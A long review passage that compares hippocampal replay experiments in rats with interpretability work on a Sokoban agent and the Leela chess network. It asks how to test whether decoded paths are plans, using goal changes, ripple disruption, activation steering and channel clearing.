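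The weak point is that Widloski and Foster measured how well replay fitted the barriers in six-minute windows, which are long enough for a rat to make several journeys round the barriers. The fit was good early in the session, but a replay of any of those journeys would also fit. A stricter analysis would keep only replays of routes that the rat had not yet run that day. They also changed the barriers and Home together. The barrier score does not depend on where Home is, so it still isolates the effect of the layout, but the experiment cannot show how replay would respond if only the goal moved.

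Some replays did pass through barriers. When the researchers simulated a network whose connections mixed the old layout with the new one, most of its sequences went around a new barrier and a few went through. The recorded replays that passed through barriers could therefore be traces of earlier layouts rather than failed plans.

A path can also appear too early to be a response to the change. In *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus*, brief sequences during waking rest depicted a detour both before and after the animals had experienced it, and some occurred while the detour was closed. An experimenter who started looking only after opening the detour could mistake such a sequence for a new plan. The fair measure is how much more often the path appears after the detour opens than before.

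### An efficient path before it became a habit

In *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki (2020) tracked replay while rats learned a new route. The rats ran from a start area to a checkpoint with a small reward, then to a goal area with a reward ten times as large. After 11 to 14 trials, the researchers moved the checkpoint. At first the rats went by the old checkpoint to the goal area, then doubled back to the new checkpoint. They took an average of 26 trials, or about half an hour, to settle on the direct route.

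In the last third of this learning period, bursts of hippocampal activity came to represent the direct path from the start to the new checkpoint more often than any other path, though the rats were still mostly taking other routes. On average, representation of the direct path began to increase 16 trials before the rats settled on the efficient route, but this lead varied greatly among the five rats (standard deviation 19.5 trials).

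Igata and colleagues describe the path as one the rats had never exploited, meaning they had not adopted it. The rats had already run it a few times, though, so replay could have drawn on memories of those runs. The result shows that replay does not simply reflect the rat's most frequent behaviour, but it does not show that replay can represent a path before the rat has run it.

Value learning for later use explains several details well. Activity favoured the approaches to the new checkpoint over the path from there to the goal area, although the goal's reward was much larger. In Mattar and Daw's theory, an update is useful when it changes a choice, and the part of the route that the rats had to relearn was the way to the checkpoint. Reverse replays also became more common in the open field as learning went on, as value learning predicts after a reward appears in a new place. Only about 28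 per cent of the bursts were ordered enough to count as forward or reverse replay, but these showed a similar shift towards the new paths.

In other rats, Igata and colleagues disrupted the bursts by delivering an electrical pulse whenever they detected a ripple. These rats switched between routes more often after first finding the efficient one, but control rats that received each pulse 250 milliseconds late did not. The disrupted rats needed no more trials than the controls to find the efficient route or to meet the researchers' criterion for having learned it.

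If the rats had used the bursts to work out the efficient route, those whose bursts were disrupted should have found it later. No delay was detected, which suggests that the bursts helped the rats stick to a route they had found some other way. This conclusion is tentative because the stimulated groups had only 12 rats in total, so a modest delay could have gone unnoticed. The pulses would also have missed any replay that occurred without a ripple, which Widloski and Foster (2025) report in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*.

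### A goal that moves along a straight track

On a straight track, an experimenter can move the goal without changing any route. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, recorded nine rats on a track with ten identical water wells. The rats ran back and forth between the two ends, stopping for water at a middle well. This middle goal stayed put for a block of 4 to 15 trials, moved for a second block, and moved back for a third.

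The researchers decoded activity from the three seconds before each run, while the rat was still at a well. Before runs to the middle goal, the sequences mostly covered the stretch between the rat and that goal and dropped off sharply beyond it. When the middle goal moved, sequences became more common near its new position, then less common there when the old goal returned. A position decoder trained on one block stayed accurate in the others, so a change in the decoder does not explain the shift.

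This is good evidence that the goal affects how far the sequences reach. It is weaker evidence of planning before practice, because each block began with an introductory trial. Lights under all ten wells signalled that the goal had changed, and water was already waiting at the new goal. By the next trial, the rat had drunk there once and could remember doing so. It had also run the whole track many times, so it only had to stop at a new place on a familiar route.

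Golipour and colleagues also silenced the nucleus reuniens, a region of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. The sequences became less biased towards the goal, though the hippocampus still represented position normally. Information about the goal therefore seems to come partly from outside the hippocampus. That information could concern either a remembered reward or a planned destination.

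### Hungry rats and thirsty rats

Experimenters can change what a rat wants without moving anything in the maze. Four rats could choose freely between food in the left arm of a T-maze and water in the right. Before each session, the experimenters deprived the rats of either food or water. This changed which arm was the better destination without teaching the rats anything new about where things were.

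The rats went more often to the food arm when they were hungry and to the water arm when they were thirsty. Their replay shifted the other way, favouring the food arm more when they were thirsty than when they were hungry. The shift was already present while the rats rested before the day's first run, and running the maze did not reverse it. In these rest periods, replay shifted in the opposite direction to behaviour in 13 of the 15 session-to-session changes.

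This is the cleanest change of goal in the animal evidence, because the rats did not need to visit a new place to know what they wanted. The replayed paths changed with the goal, but in the opposite direction from what we would expect of an adopted plan. A test that looked only for a change would count this result as a success, so the test must also require the new path to suit the new goal.

Recent experience does not explain the result either, because replay favoured the arm the rats were visiting less, and a strong preference on one day did not predict a strong replay bias on the next. Replay may help to preserve memories of places the animal is neglecting, which would make it useful for later choices. The bias was present at rest, well before any particular choice, which counts against reading the neglected arm as an option the rats considered and rejected while planning.

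### A direction map can pass

Hippocampal activity can also change when the goal moves without representing a path. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, trained five rats on a maze of raised hexagonal platforms. At each stage a rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rose, then chose between them. While it waited, it looked around in every direction, so the researchers could compare a cell's firing when the rat faced the goal with its firing when the rat faced away.

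Of 456 place cells, 142 fired according to the rat's heading relative to a particular point, called a convergence sink. These points were scattered across and beyond the maze but clustered around the goal in four of the five rats. The researchers summed the cells' firing on each platform to get an arrow, and the arrows converged near the goal.

Four of the rats then learned a new goal within a single session, and the arrows converged there instead. Of the 28 cells that had a sink both before and after the switch, 64 per cent had a sink that moved towards the new goal. The place fields of these cells moved only slightly. The arrows also pointed away from the goal before wrong choices, even though the rat did not yet know which platforms would rise.

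An experimenter could follow these arrows to the new goal and draw a route, as with any map of preferred directions, but the cells need not represent that route. Ormond and O'Keefe compared the two goals after some training on the new one, so the result does not strictly meet the requirement that the change come before practice. But a direction map could in principle update sooner.

A barrier can distinguish a path from an arrow that points straight at the goal. If the only way round begins by leading away from the goal, the arrow will point into the barrier, while a suitable path will start in the other direction. However, an agent could also pass this test by learning a preferred direction for every place that took the barrier into account. The path might also reflect map-building. In recordings from a maze with four rooms, Bakermans and colleagues found new place fields after replay at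 a door that had recently locked, so replay can respond to a blocked route by updating the map.

### Sokoban levels that change during play

In Sokoban, an experimenter can change the board between two moves and decode the network's response at once. Bush and colleagues did this with walls, and they also gave their DRC agent boards unlike any in its training. They show 20 cases in all, each on a level they had designed by hand:

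| Change | Cases | Decoded path |
|---|---|---|
| A new wall blocks an obvious route | 5 | Takes another route in all 5 |
| A wall disappears, opening a shorter route | 5 | Switches to the shorter route in 3 |
| The level has five or six boxes and targets instead of four | 5 | Connects boxes to targets |
| The player is missing from the board | 5 | Connects boxes to targets |

Bush and colleagues present these cases as illustrations. They chose the layouts and do not report how often the path adapts across a larger set of levels. "5 out of 5" is therefore not a general success rate, and an unselected sample might give a different result.

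The cases with new walls come closest to the test. The wall appeared after the agent's first step, on a square that was already part of the route the probe had decoded. Over the next few steps, the decoded route changed to go around the wall. The agent had never taken that detour in that level, so it was not recalling a previous run. Its 250 million steps of training must have taught it a lot about walls and boxes in general, but a planner needs that knowledge too.

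The two failures with disappearing walls are harder to interpret because the old route still led to the target. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. An agent that does this may still have a plan, just as a person with a settled way to work still has one if they don't notice that a shortcut has opened. Adding a wall is therefore a stricter test than removing one, because it makes the old path unusable.

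The boards with no player help test whether the arrows are only a forecast of what the agent will do. Without a player, no box will ever move, so an accurate forecast would be "never" on every square. The probe still decoded routes from boxes to targets, which suggests that the network was connecting boxes with targets rather than predicting events. The routes could still be a forecast, because the network had never seen a board without a player and might have predicted pushes as it would on an ordinary board. Bush and colleagues do not explain why the routes later vanished in some of these levels.

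### Two boards for Leela

Leela works in a single pass with no memory, so the experimenter has to run it once on the original position and once on an altered one, then compare the moves that the same frozen probe decodes. The experimenter cannot change the board after Leela has formed a line of play and watch that line change. The goal of chess stays the same, so only the route to winning can change.

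Jenner and colleagues already had a method for producing suitable pairs of positions, because they needed altered boards for activation patching. But their probe's input includes the landing square of Leela's first move. If the alteration changes the first move, the decoded third move might change only because the probe received a different landing square. The best pairs would keep the first move the same and force the third move to land somewhere else. For comparison, the experimenter would make equally small alterations that leave the whole line unchanged.

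If the decoded follow-up moved to the correct square, it would show that the probe's output depends on details of the position that matter for the line, but not that Leela had revised a path, because Leela has no earlier path to replace.

### Goals on the board and goals in memory

Some results are easier to obtain in Sokoban than in rats, because the targets are always in the network's input, whereas a rat has to remember an unmarked well. Moving a target changes that input immediately, and almost anything computed from it could change too. Even a probe trained on the raw board, without the network, might give different answers. When a rat stands in the same place among identical wells and its replay shifts towards a new goal, the change must come from something inside the rat.

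The rat usually has to find a hidden goal before it can remember it, and finding it provides the practice that the test is meant to exclude. The network, however, can receive information about a change without moving. The two kinds of experiment complement each other because Sokoban allows exact timing, while the rat experiments show that a path can depend on a remembered goal.

A compromise would be to show the network a moved target for one step and then remove it from the input. If the decoded path still led to the target's new location, the network would have stored either the goal or the route. The DRC learned with its targets always in view, so we could conclude little if it failed. The test would be fairer for the ForageWorld agent, which has to remember where it found food.

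### Moving a target in Sokoban

None of the 20 cases above involves moving a target. An experiment that moved one would apply the test directly and could use the existing DRC agent and probes. The proposed design below combines the controls from the animal and network studies.

The experimenter trains the probe on ordinary levels and then freezes it. In a new level, the agent computes until the decoded arrows have led a box to its target for several ticks in a row. The experimenter then moves only the target and holds the player still so that the agent can't practise. The probe reads the network after every tick, and the experimenter counts the ticks until the arrows lead the box to the new target by legal pushes and continue to do so for at least three ticks.

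Take this small board, surrounded by walls. The empty cells are open floor.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player | | | |
| 2 | | Box | | Old target |
| 3 | | Wall | | |
| 4 | | New target | | |

With the old target, the player goes to A2 and pushes the box right twice. The new target is directly below the box, but the wall at B3 is in the way. Pushing the box left or up would leave it stuck against an outer wall. The player has to push it right to C2, go round to C1, push it down twice to C4, and then go round to D4 and push it left. The arrows should point right at B2, down at C2 and C3, and left at C4. A simple map of goal directions would fail because its arrow from the box to the new target would point into the wall.

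Suppose the probe gives these readings:

| Ticks after the move | B2 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Box would end at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | Right | None | None | D2, the old target |
| 1 | Right | Right | None | None | D2 |
| 2 | Right | Right | None | Left | D2 |
| 3 | Right | Right | Down | Left | D2 |
| 4 | Right | Down | Down | Left | B4, the new target |
| 5 | Right | Down | Down | Left | B4 |
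| 6 | Right | Down | Down | Left | B4 |

The decoded path takes four ticks to fit the new target. The DRC moves after every three ticks, so an agent free to act would have made its first move while the path still led to the old target. That move would do no harm here, since both routes begin with the same push. But if the box had already been at C2, another push to the right would have trapped it against the wall. Keeping the player still prevents such a mistake from ending the test early.

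As a control, the experimenter makes an irrelevant change of similar size. Moving the target alters two squares, D2 and B4, so in a second copy of the level the experimenter keeps the target at D2 and turns two other squares, A3 and A4, into walls. Neither square matters for the old route, so the arrows should still lead to D2. If they scatter and then re-form, the network is reacting to any change in the board, and part of the four ticks may be recovery from the disturbance.

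A further comparison would show whether the old path helps or hinders the agent after the target moves. The experimenter clears the network's memory, presents the board with the target already at B4, and counts the ticks until a suitable path appears. If this takes six ticks, the agent probably saved time after the move by keeping the arrow at B2. If it takes two, the old path probably slowed the agent down. Over many levels, the experimenter would report the median number of ticks for each condition and the share of levels in which no suitable path appeared within a set limit, such as 15 ticks.

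Targets never move during the DRC's training, so an agent that kept its old path after a target moved might still be planning, on the reasonable assumption that targets stay put. To check, the experimenter could train a second agent on levels in which targets sometimes move, then test it on new layouts. If that agent adapted and the original did not, the original's failure would reflect what it had learned to expect and would not rule out that its arrows were a plan.

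## Does success depend on the decoded path?

A decoded path could change to match a moved target perfectly and still be only a forecast, with no effect on what the agent does. To tell a forecast from a plan, an experimenter has to interfere with the path itself and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Experiments of this kind can support three separate claims. The path is necessary if removing it makes the agent do worse. It is sufficient if installing it makes the agent follow it. The effect is specific if it depends on which path the experimenter removes or installs.

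Each claim needs a control, meaning an intervention of similar strength that leaves the path alone:

necessity = success after the control − success after removing the path

sufficiency = P(agent takes route r | r installed) − P(agent takes route r | control)

specificity = fall in success when the removed path was the right one − fall in success when it was not

A plan may not be strictly necessary for success, because the agent may have another way to succeed. A hiker who always uses a map may still get home without it by following signposts. So if removing a decoded path doesn't make the agent less successful, this is weak evidence that the path wasn't a plan, unless the experimenter knows that the agent had no other way to succeed.

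Harm can be misleading too. Suppose a rat has to choose the left arm of a maze on half its trials and the right arm on the other half. The experimenter interrupts every replay of the left arm with an electrical pulse, and the rat's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent. Two quite different explanations fit that fall:

| | Accuracy when left is correct | Accuracy when right is correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
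| Delayed pulses (control) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The rat needed its replays of the left arm | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| The pulses disturbed the rat in general | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Specificity is 20 percentage points if the rat needed the replays and zero if the pulses simply disturbed it. An experiment that interrupts all replays, whatever they depict, can't measure specificity.

Worse performance after replay is blocked may also reflect lost learning. Blocking replay for a week could make an animal navigate worse even if no replay ever guided the choice that followed it.

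### Harm without a route

Lost learning is a real possibility, because disturbing the brain around ripples impairs learning even in a task with no route, where no path could be missing. In *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012) trained rabbits to blink at a signal that came shortly before an unpleasant event at the eye. Between trials, they showed the rabbits a bright light. Learning was particularly poor when the light came just after ripples. The light left the ripples intact but set off a theta rhythm, so it probably interfered with whatever normally follows a ripple.

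The timing of a disruption can also separate its effect on learning from its effect on choice. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009), researchers removed ripples only after each training period, and the rats still did worse at a spatial memory task. Good performance therefore depended on ripples that came after one day's choices and long before the next day's.

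*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (Bhattarai and Dragoi, 2026) reports a more striking case. Over six to eight weeks, rats learned that each of six flavours meant food at the end of a particular maze arm. The researchers then changed three or all six of the pairings. The rats met each new pairing three times in one session, mostly performing at chance, and then rested or slept in a separate box. When they returned to the maze, they were well above chance on all the new pairings at once. They learned a new set in about one session, compared with about 16 for the original set.

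When Bhattarai and Dragoi disrupted ripples during the rest period, the rapid learning did not happen. This suggests the ripples were necessary for offline learning, as we would expect if replay trains the animal for later. Any contribution they made came before the rat returned to the maze and received its next flavour cue, so under the definitions used here it is background planning at most.

### Interrupting ripples in a W-shaped maze

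To test whether replay guides the present choice, researchers have to disrupt replay while the animal is doing the task. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) did this on a W-shaped track in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*. The rats earned food by visiting the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right, and so on. In the "inbound" part of the task, the rat always had to return from an outer arm to the centre. In the "outbound" part, it had to go from the centre to the outer arm it had not just visited, which required it to remember where it had been.

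Whenever the equipment detected a ripple, it sent a single pulse into the hippocampus. The pulse ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds and silenced most firing for about a tenth of a second. Four control rats received the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds late, after the ripple, and another four had no implants.

The six rats with disrupted ripples made more outbound errors than the eight controls on all eight days of training, and all six learned the outbound rule more slowly than any control. They learned the inbound part as fast as the controls and performed it just as well. Their place fields were as stable as the controls', and their hippocampus still reactivated the day's firing patterns during rest periods off the track.

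The normal inbound performance is good evidence against general damage. A rat dazed or distracted by the pulses should have made more mistakes on both parts, unless the inbound part was too easy to show the effect. The delayed pulses also rule out most side effects of stimulation.

Lost learning is harder to exclude, because the disruption continued throughout training. Jadhav and colleagues give two reasons to think the rats also had trouble applying the rule. The outbound deficit persisted on later days, when most of the rats were already above chance. And three control rats, which had learned the rule with ripples intact, performed worse when the researchers switched them to real disruption on days 9 and 10.

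Even so, the pulses may have impaired memory rather than route planning. A rat about to leave the centre arm has to know which outer arm it visited last, and a ripple could help it store or recall that. The rat could then pick the other arm by rule. The pulses interrupted ripples everywhere on the track, regardless of what they represented, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

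Making ripples longer had the opposite effect. In a later experiment with the same rule, researchers used light to activate CA1 cells whenever they detected a ripple, which roughly doubled its duration. The rats made more correct outbound choices, but their inbound choices did not improve. Light at a random delay after the ripple did not help. The cells that began firing during the extra time tended to have place fields in the side arms, so the longer ripples covered more of the routes the rats might take.

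The experiment shows that longer ripples are enough to improve memory in this task, but not that a replayed path is enough to produce a choice. The light excited cells across the region, and the activity already under way influenced which of them fired, so the light did not select an arm. To show that a replayed path is enough, the researchers would have had to lengthen replays of the wrong arm and find that the rats chose that arm more often.

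### Ripple disruption that did no harm

Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, used the same kind of pulse as the W-maze experiments to disrupt ripples in three tasks where rats had to use a recent memory to choose where to go. They found no effect in any of the tasks. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the W-maze results, that rats need ripples whenever they make this kind of choice.

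In one task, five rats collected food from four arms of an eight-arm maze, then had to find the other four without revisiting any arm. The set of arms was new on every trial. The rats had learned the general rule beforehand, so disrupting their ripples could affect only their memory for that trial and their use of it. They completed 68 per cent of trials without error when the researchers disrupted their ripples, 73 per cent with delayed pulses and 72 per cent with no pulses.

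In another task, the researchers put food in the same four arms all day and gave five rats 25 trials to learn which ones. The rats learned the day's arms after about 11 trials with disruption and about 9 in each control condition, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also didn't spend longer at the centre of the maze with disruption, as they might have if they were less sure where to go.

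Deceuninck and Kloosterman conclude that awake ripples probably act over an hour or more. This would explain the slow learning in the W-maze, where the rats practised one sequence for days. It is a weaker explanation for the three control rats that got worse after learning the sequence.

The evidence for no effect is also less precise than it looks. The first task included about 150 trials in each condition. If we treat the trials as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a fall, relative to delayed pulses, of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The researchers did not include a task in which the same disruption reliably causes errors, so we can't be sure it was as effective as in the W-maze.

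### Finding the way home without a hippocampus

The best-known evidence that replay predicts a rat's route comes from an open-arena task in which rats kept returning to a Home well. Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues (2023), in *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus*, rebuilt the task to test whether rats could do it with most of the hippocampus switched off. They infused muscimol, a drug that stops neurons firing, forty minutes before a session. In separate anaesthetised rats, the dose cut evoked firing by 99 per cent in the upper part of the hippocampus and by 85 per cent in the intermediate part.

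On the second to fourth trials of the day, when Home was still new, the 28 rats took longer paths there with the drug than without it. From the fifth trial on, the difference was no longer significant. The drugged rats were running new routes to a remembered place, as in the original experiment, with very little hippocampal activity available for replay.

An ineffective drug would have produced the same result, so the researchers gave 15 of these rats the same dose before a swimming task. The rats had to find a hidden platform and remember its location for the rest of the day. On the drug, they barely improved from one trial to the next.

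Duszkiewicz and colleagues think the rats returned to Home by path integration. A rat doing this keeps a running total of its turns and distances as it wanders from Home looking for food, then uses the total to head straight back. If another part of the brain does this calculation, the hippocampal replays might only reflect the result. They would then be forecasts, with no influence on the rat's path.

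This result is strong evidence against the claim that rats need replay in that arena. It is weaker evidence about what replay does when the hippocampus is working. The drug took effect well before the session, so the rats had time to switch to another method, and a rat that normally plans with replay might still manage without it. The early-trial deficit also suggests that the hippocampus helps the rat learn the new location. The researchers suspect that rats might depend more on replay when the arena has barriers, because a wall would block the straight path back.

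More recently, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) switched the hippocampus off for much shorter periods in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*. They trained rats to remember which of six sand-filled wells contained food that day. One group started from different sides of the arena, so they had to remember the well's place in the room. The second group always started from the same side on a given day and could repeat the same movements. When the researchers drew curtains round the arena to hide the landmarks, the first group's performance fell to near chance, while the second group did as well as before.

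The researchers then used light to silence cells in CA1 while the rat waited in the start box, just before it set off. The rats that relied on the room chose the wrong well more often. The others were unaffected, as were rats without the light-sensitive protein. Silencing the cells for the whole run lowered accuracy only slightly more, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is probably the best evidence that the hippocampus contributes to the choice the rat is about to make. The interference came just before the run, and the rats that repeated their movements control for distraction by the light. In recordings from other rats in the same task, cells with fields at the well the rat would try first were active more often than chance would predict during the last ten seconds in the start box, even before wrong choices.

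This result is not yet evidence that the rats needed a path. Silencing CA1 would remove a memory of the well, a sense of where the start box is, or a route between the two, and losing any of them could cause errors. The recordings tracked calcium in the cells, which changes too slowly to show whether the cells fired in a replay sequence, so Gobbo and colleagues draw no conclusions about replay.

### Breaking the order of firing

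If success depends on the decoded path, scrambling the order in which place cells fire should impair performance even if the cells keep firing. A team including Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz of Cornell University came close to testing this by disrupting CA1's input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex while rats were running. Cells still fired in their usual places, and cells that normally fired together still did. But theta sequences broke down, and later replays lost their order too.

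The rats then had trouble learning to navigate efficiently between rewarded places on a board with many wells. Gobbo and colleagues note that the rats' performance on a simpler task, associating a context with a reward, was not impaired. In a university press release, Bowyer describes the result as a decoupling of two types of memory.

This controls for general damage much better than a drug or a pulse does, because the same cells remained active and the rats could still learn. The harm depended on the order of firing, which defines a path. However, the interference affected every sequence, not just one route. It also took place during learning and damaged both theta sequences and replay, so damage to either could have caused the rats' difficulties.

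Another experiment suggests that the loss of theta sequences could account for much of the harm. In *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* (2025), researchers stimulated the septum, a region that helps to set the theta rhythm, only while rats were running. Theta sequences broke down, but individual place cells kept their fields and replay during pauses was normal. The rats still did worse at an alternation task, particularly in its more demanding part, and the deficit lasted after the stimulation ended.

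Normal replay was therefore not enough for good performance in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*. The lasting deficit also suggests that the disruption impaired learning. If the rats had only lacked theta sequences at the moment of choice, their performance should have recovered once the sequences returned.

Sometimes an animal fails a task even though its map of space can still be decoded. *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval* reports that mice had trouble retrieving a recent memory when light pulses made their theta rhythm irregular. The stimulation did not change the strength, rate or duration of ripples. Place cells also still represented space normally, so an experimenter might have decoded the right places from these mice. Perhaps the rest of the brain could not use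 the signal without a regular theta rhythm.

### Changing a single replayed route

None of these experiments changed one replayed route and tested whether the rat's choice changed to match. The pulses in the W-maze and those used by Igata and colleagues interrupted ripples of every kind. Muscimol and light silenced cells regardless of where their fields were.

Training rats to produce more replay doesn't solve the problem either. *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2024) used the eight-arm maze task in which replay had favoured previously rewarded places. At one of the two central ports, a rat now received food as soon as it produced a large enough ripple. Over many days, the rats learned to produce ripples about twice as often there, before the reward, as at the other port.

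After the reward, the trained rats left the port sooner and produced fewer ripples. Over the whole visit, their ripple rate did not differ significantly from that of untrained rats. This compensation makes it hard to link a change in behaviour to the extra ripples. More importantly, the training changed how often the rats replayed paths but did not target particular paths, and the replays still depicted a range of places, as before.

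Duszkiewicz and colleagues suggest identifying particular replays of upcoming paths and disrupting only those, but this is hard to do quickly enough. The W-maze pulses ended a ripple within 25 milliseconds, before anyone could have known where the replay was heading. A decoder that works in 20-millisecond slices needs perhaps three slices to tell a left-arm path from a right-arm path, and by then a third or more of a typical event is over. Interrupting the replay at that point would cut off the end of the path, where the two paths differ most, but the rest of the brain might already have received enough of the path to use it.

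A convincing experiment would interrupt left-arm replays on some trials and an equal number of right-arm replays on others, during the last few seconds before the choice. If the replays are candidate paths, interrupting left-arm replays should shift the rat's choices in the opposite direction from interrupting right-arm replays. To show that a replay is sufficient to steer the choice, the experimenter would also have to make the place cells along one arm fire in order and find that the rat then tends to go down that arm.

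### Steering the Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, researchers have replaced part of an agent's decoded route and watched the agent take a different one, an experiment that no one has yet done in rats.

Bush and colleagues steered their DRC agent on two types of level, using 200 levels of each. Every level had a short and a long route, either for the player to walk to its destination or for a box to reach its target. Each step reduces the agent's reward, so the short route earns more. When the researchers edited the network's third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of the walking levels and 80.6 per cent of the box levels.

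They also made edits of the same form using random vectors, which succeeded much less often. This control matters because any large disturbance might make the agent leave its preferred route, and these levels have only one obvious alternative. The gap between real and random edits shows that the direction of the change in the activations mattered, which supports both sufficiency and specificity.

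However, the edits closed the short route as well as pointing to the long one, and closing the short route may account for much of their effect. If the network treats the short route as closed, it may find the long one by itself, as it did when a new wall appeared. The edits installed only part of the long route, so the network had to supply the remaining steps. That fits a network that builds a route from partial information better than one that reads off a stored list of moves. But it also means the experiment did not test whether the agent would follow a complete path chosen by someone else.

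The levels were also handcrafted to make the test clear. Both routes led to a solution, and the longer one took only a few extra steps. We can't infer from the 98.8 per cent figure how easily anyone could steer the agent on an ordinary level, where most alternatives to its own route waste many moves or make the puzzle unsolvable.

### A probe that predicts but barely steers

Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted the player's walk well, but on difficult levels from the standard collection, editing the player's direction worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases, compared with 49.3 per cent for the boxes.

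An agent that chose among the four directions at random would move in the requested direction a quarter of the time. The figure of 7.1 per cent is well below that, so the edits did not even make the agent move randomly. In most cases it must have kept to its own route. Even with three tries, the edits to the player's direction succeeded only 20.7 per cent of the time, while a random agent would have managed about 58 per cent, ignoring walls and dead ends. The box result of 49.3 per cent is well above chance, because random moves would rarely push a given box in a given direction.

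Such a probe is predictive but barely causal, if at all. A researcher who had stopped after training the probes might have concluded that the agent holds a plan for its walk much as it does for its boxes.

Yet Bush and colleagues steered the player's walk almost every time. The two groups trained separate networks, edited different numbers of squares and scored success differently, so the difference in results has several possible explanations. The most interesting is that the boxes constrain the player's walk more in some levels than in others. In the handcrafted levels, the player can reach the same place by two routes, and the boxes don't determine which one it takes. On a difficult level, the player often has to walk to a particular square to make the next push. To push a box right, for example, it must first get to the box's left side. An edit that sends the player elsewhere contradicts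 the box arrows, which the experimenter has left in place.

If this is correct, the player's arrows should also steer the agent on difficult levels, but only at steps where two equally good walks lead to the next push. Sorting the existing data could test this. Taufeeque and colleagues do report that they can lock the agent into one of two options when both are equally valuable.

### What happens when steering stops

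When Taufeeque and colleagues install a poor plan, they usually have to keep reapplying the edit. Once they stop, the agent forms a better plan and follows that instead.

This limits the claim of sufficiency, since the edited path guides the agent only while the experimenter maintains it. But it is also what we would hope to see from a planner. Someone who briefly believes that the long way home is the best one will change their mind on noticing a shorter road. An edit that directly controlled the agent's movements would work equally well whether the route was good or bad. The edits to the boxes instead held when two routes were equally good, tended to lapse when the installed route was worse, and mostly failed when the push would have led to an obvious dead end.

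However, the agent may return to its old route without comparing the two routes, simply because the edits covered only the current square and the old arrows outnumber the new one. An experimenter could test this by installing a complete route, with arrows on every square it crosses, and clearing the old one. If the agent still abandoned bad installed routes and kept good ones, the network would have to be evaluating them somehow.

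### Edits outside the normal range

A steered network may also be in a state that it never reaches by itself. If α is the level to which Taufeeque and colleagues raise the probe's total for the desired direction, h the list of activations and p the probe's weights for that direction, the edited activations are

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

Here p·h is the current total, and |p|² is the sum of the squared weights. This is the smallest change that brings the total up to α.

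In the small example used earlier, the activations are 3 and 1, and the weights for "right" are 0 and 2. The total is 2, and |p|² is 4. If α is 6, the second activation rises from 1 to 3. If α is 30, it rises to 15. If that activation never exceeds 4 in normal play, the network has to process a value that training never prepared it for.

The best value of α was 30 for box directions and 10 for player directions. Lower values might not produce the intended behaviour, while high ones could make the agent act at random. An edit may therefore fail because the path has no influence, because the edit was too weak, or because it was strong enough to disrupt the agent's behaviour. The researchers searched for the value that worked best with each probe, so weak edits are a less likely reason for the 7.1 per cent.

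Successful edits are less vulnerable to this problem. A broken network could produce a strange move, but it is unlikely to produce a sensible route that matches the experimenter's choice in level after level.

### Clearing the stored paths

Steering tests sufficiency. The clearest result on necessity in Sokoban comes from the path-channel study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues. The researchers classified 59 of the DRC's 96 channels (32 per layer) as path channels, meaning they can be read directly as directions of movement, and cleared the values stored in all 59.

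When the researchers cleared the channels that store the paths, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they cleared the other 37 channels. Clearing memory therefore does some general damage, but losing the stored paths does much more.

The comparison is a little unfair because it sets 59 path channels against 37 others. If every path channel mattered equally and the losses simply added up, clearing 37 of them would cause a loss of about 36 per cent (57.6 × 37 ÷ 59), still more than three times the loss from clearing the other channels. Real losses may not add up this way, so the researchers also ran a control in which they cleared an equal number of path channels, and found that the difference in size did not explain the result.

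We can conclude that the agent needs what the path channels carry from one move to the next, but not that each saved route guides the pushes it depicts. The solve rate is a single score for the whole level, and it would fall if these channels also stored something else useful, such as which squares the network had already ruled out. Zero may also be an unusual value for some channels, in which case part of the drop would come from the zeros themselves rather than the missing path.

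The network's memory stores each arrow at the square it refers to, which allows a more specific test. An experimenter could erase only the arrows along one box's route and leave those for the other three boxes intact. If the arrows are a plan, the agent should become slower or less reliable with that box and handle the others normally. This would be the Sokoban equivalent of interrupting only the left-arm replays.

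### One square in a chess position

In Leela, Jenner and colleagues patched only the square where the third move of the best line lands. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the comparison squares lowered them by 0.55.

Log odds are hard to picture, but it is easy to convert them. A fall of d multiplies the odds of a move by e^(−d), so a fall of 1.88 leaves about 15 per cent of the original odds and a fall of 0.55 leaves about 58 per cent. The effect on the probability depends on where it started:

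| Probability of the move before patching | After a fall of 1.88 | After a fall of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 37% |
| 90% | 58% | 84% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% |

A move to which Leela gives a 99 per cent probability would usually remain its first choice after either change. The average result therefore means that information at the third move's square substantially raises the probability of the correct first move, though Leela may still play that move without it.

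The comparison squares give some evidence that the effect depends on which square is patched. Patching always creates a mismatch between one square and the rest of the board, and if that mismatch fully explained the effect, the choice of square would matter much less. The patched values also come from a real position, so they are not extreme, as values after a strong steering edit can be, although Leela would never produce that combination of squares by itself.

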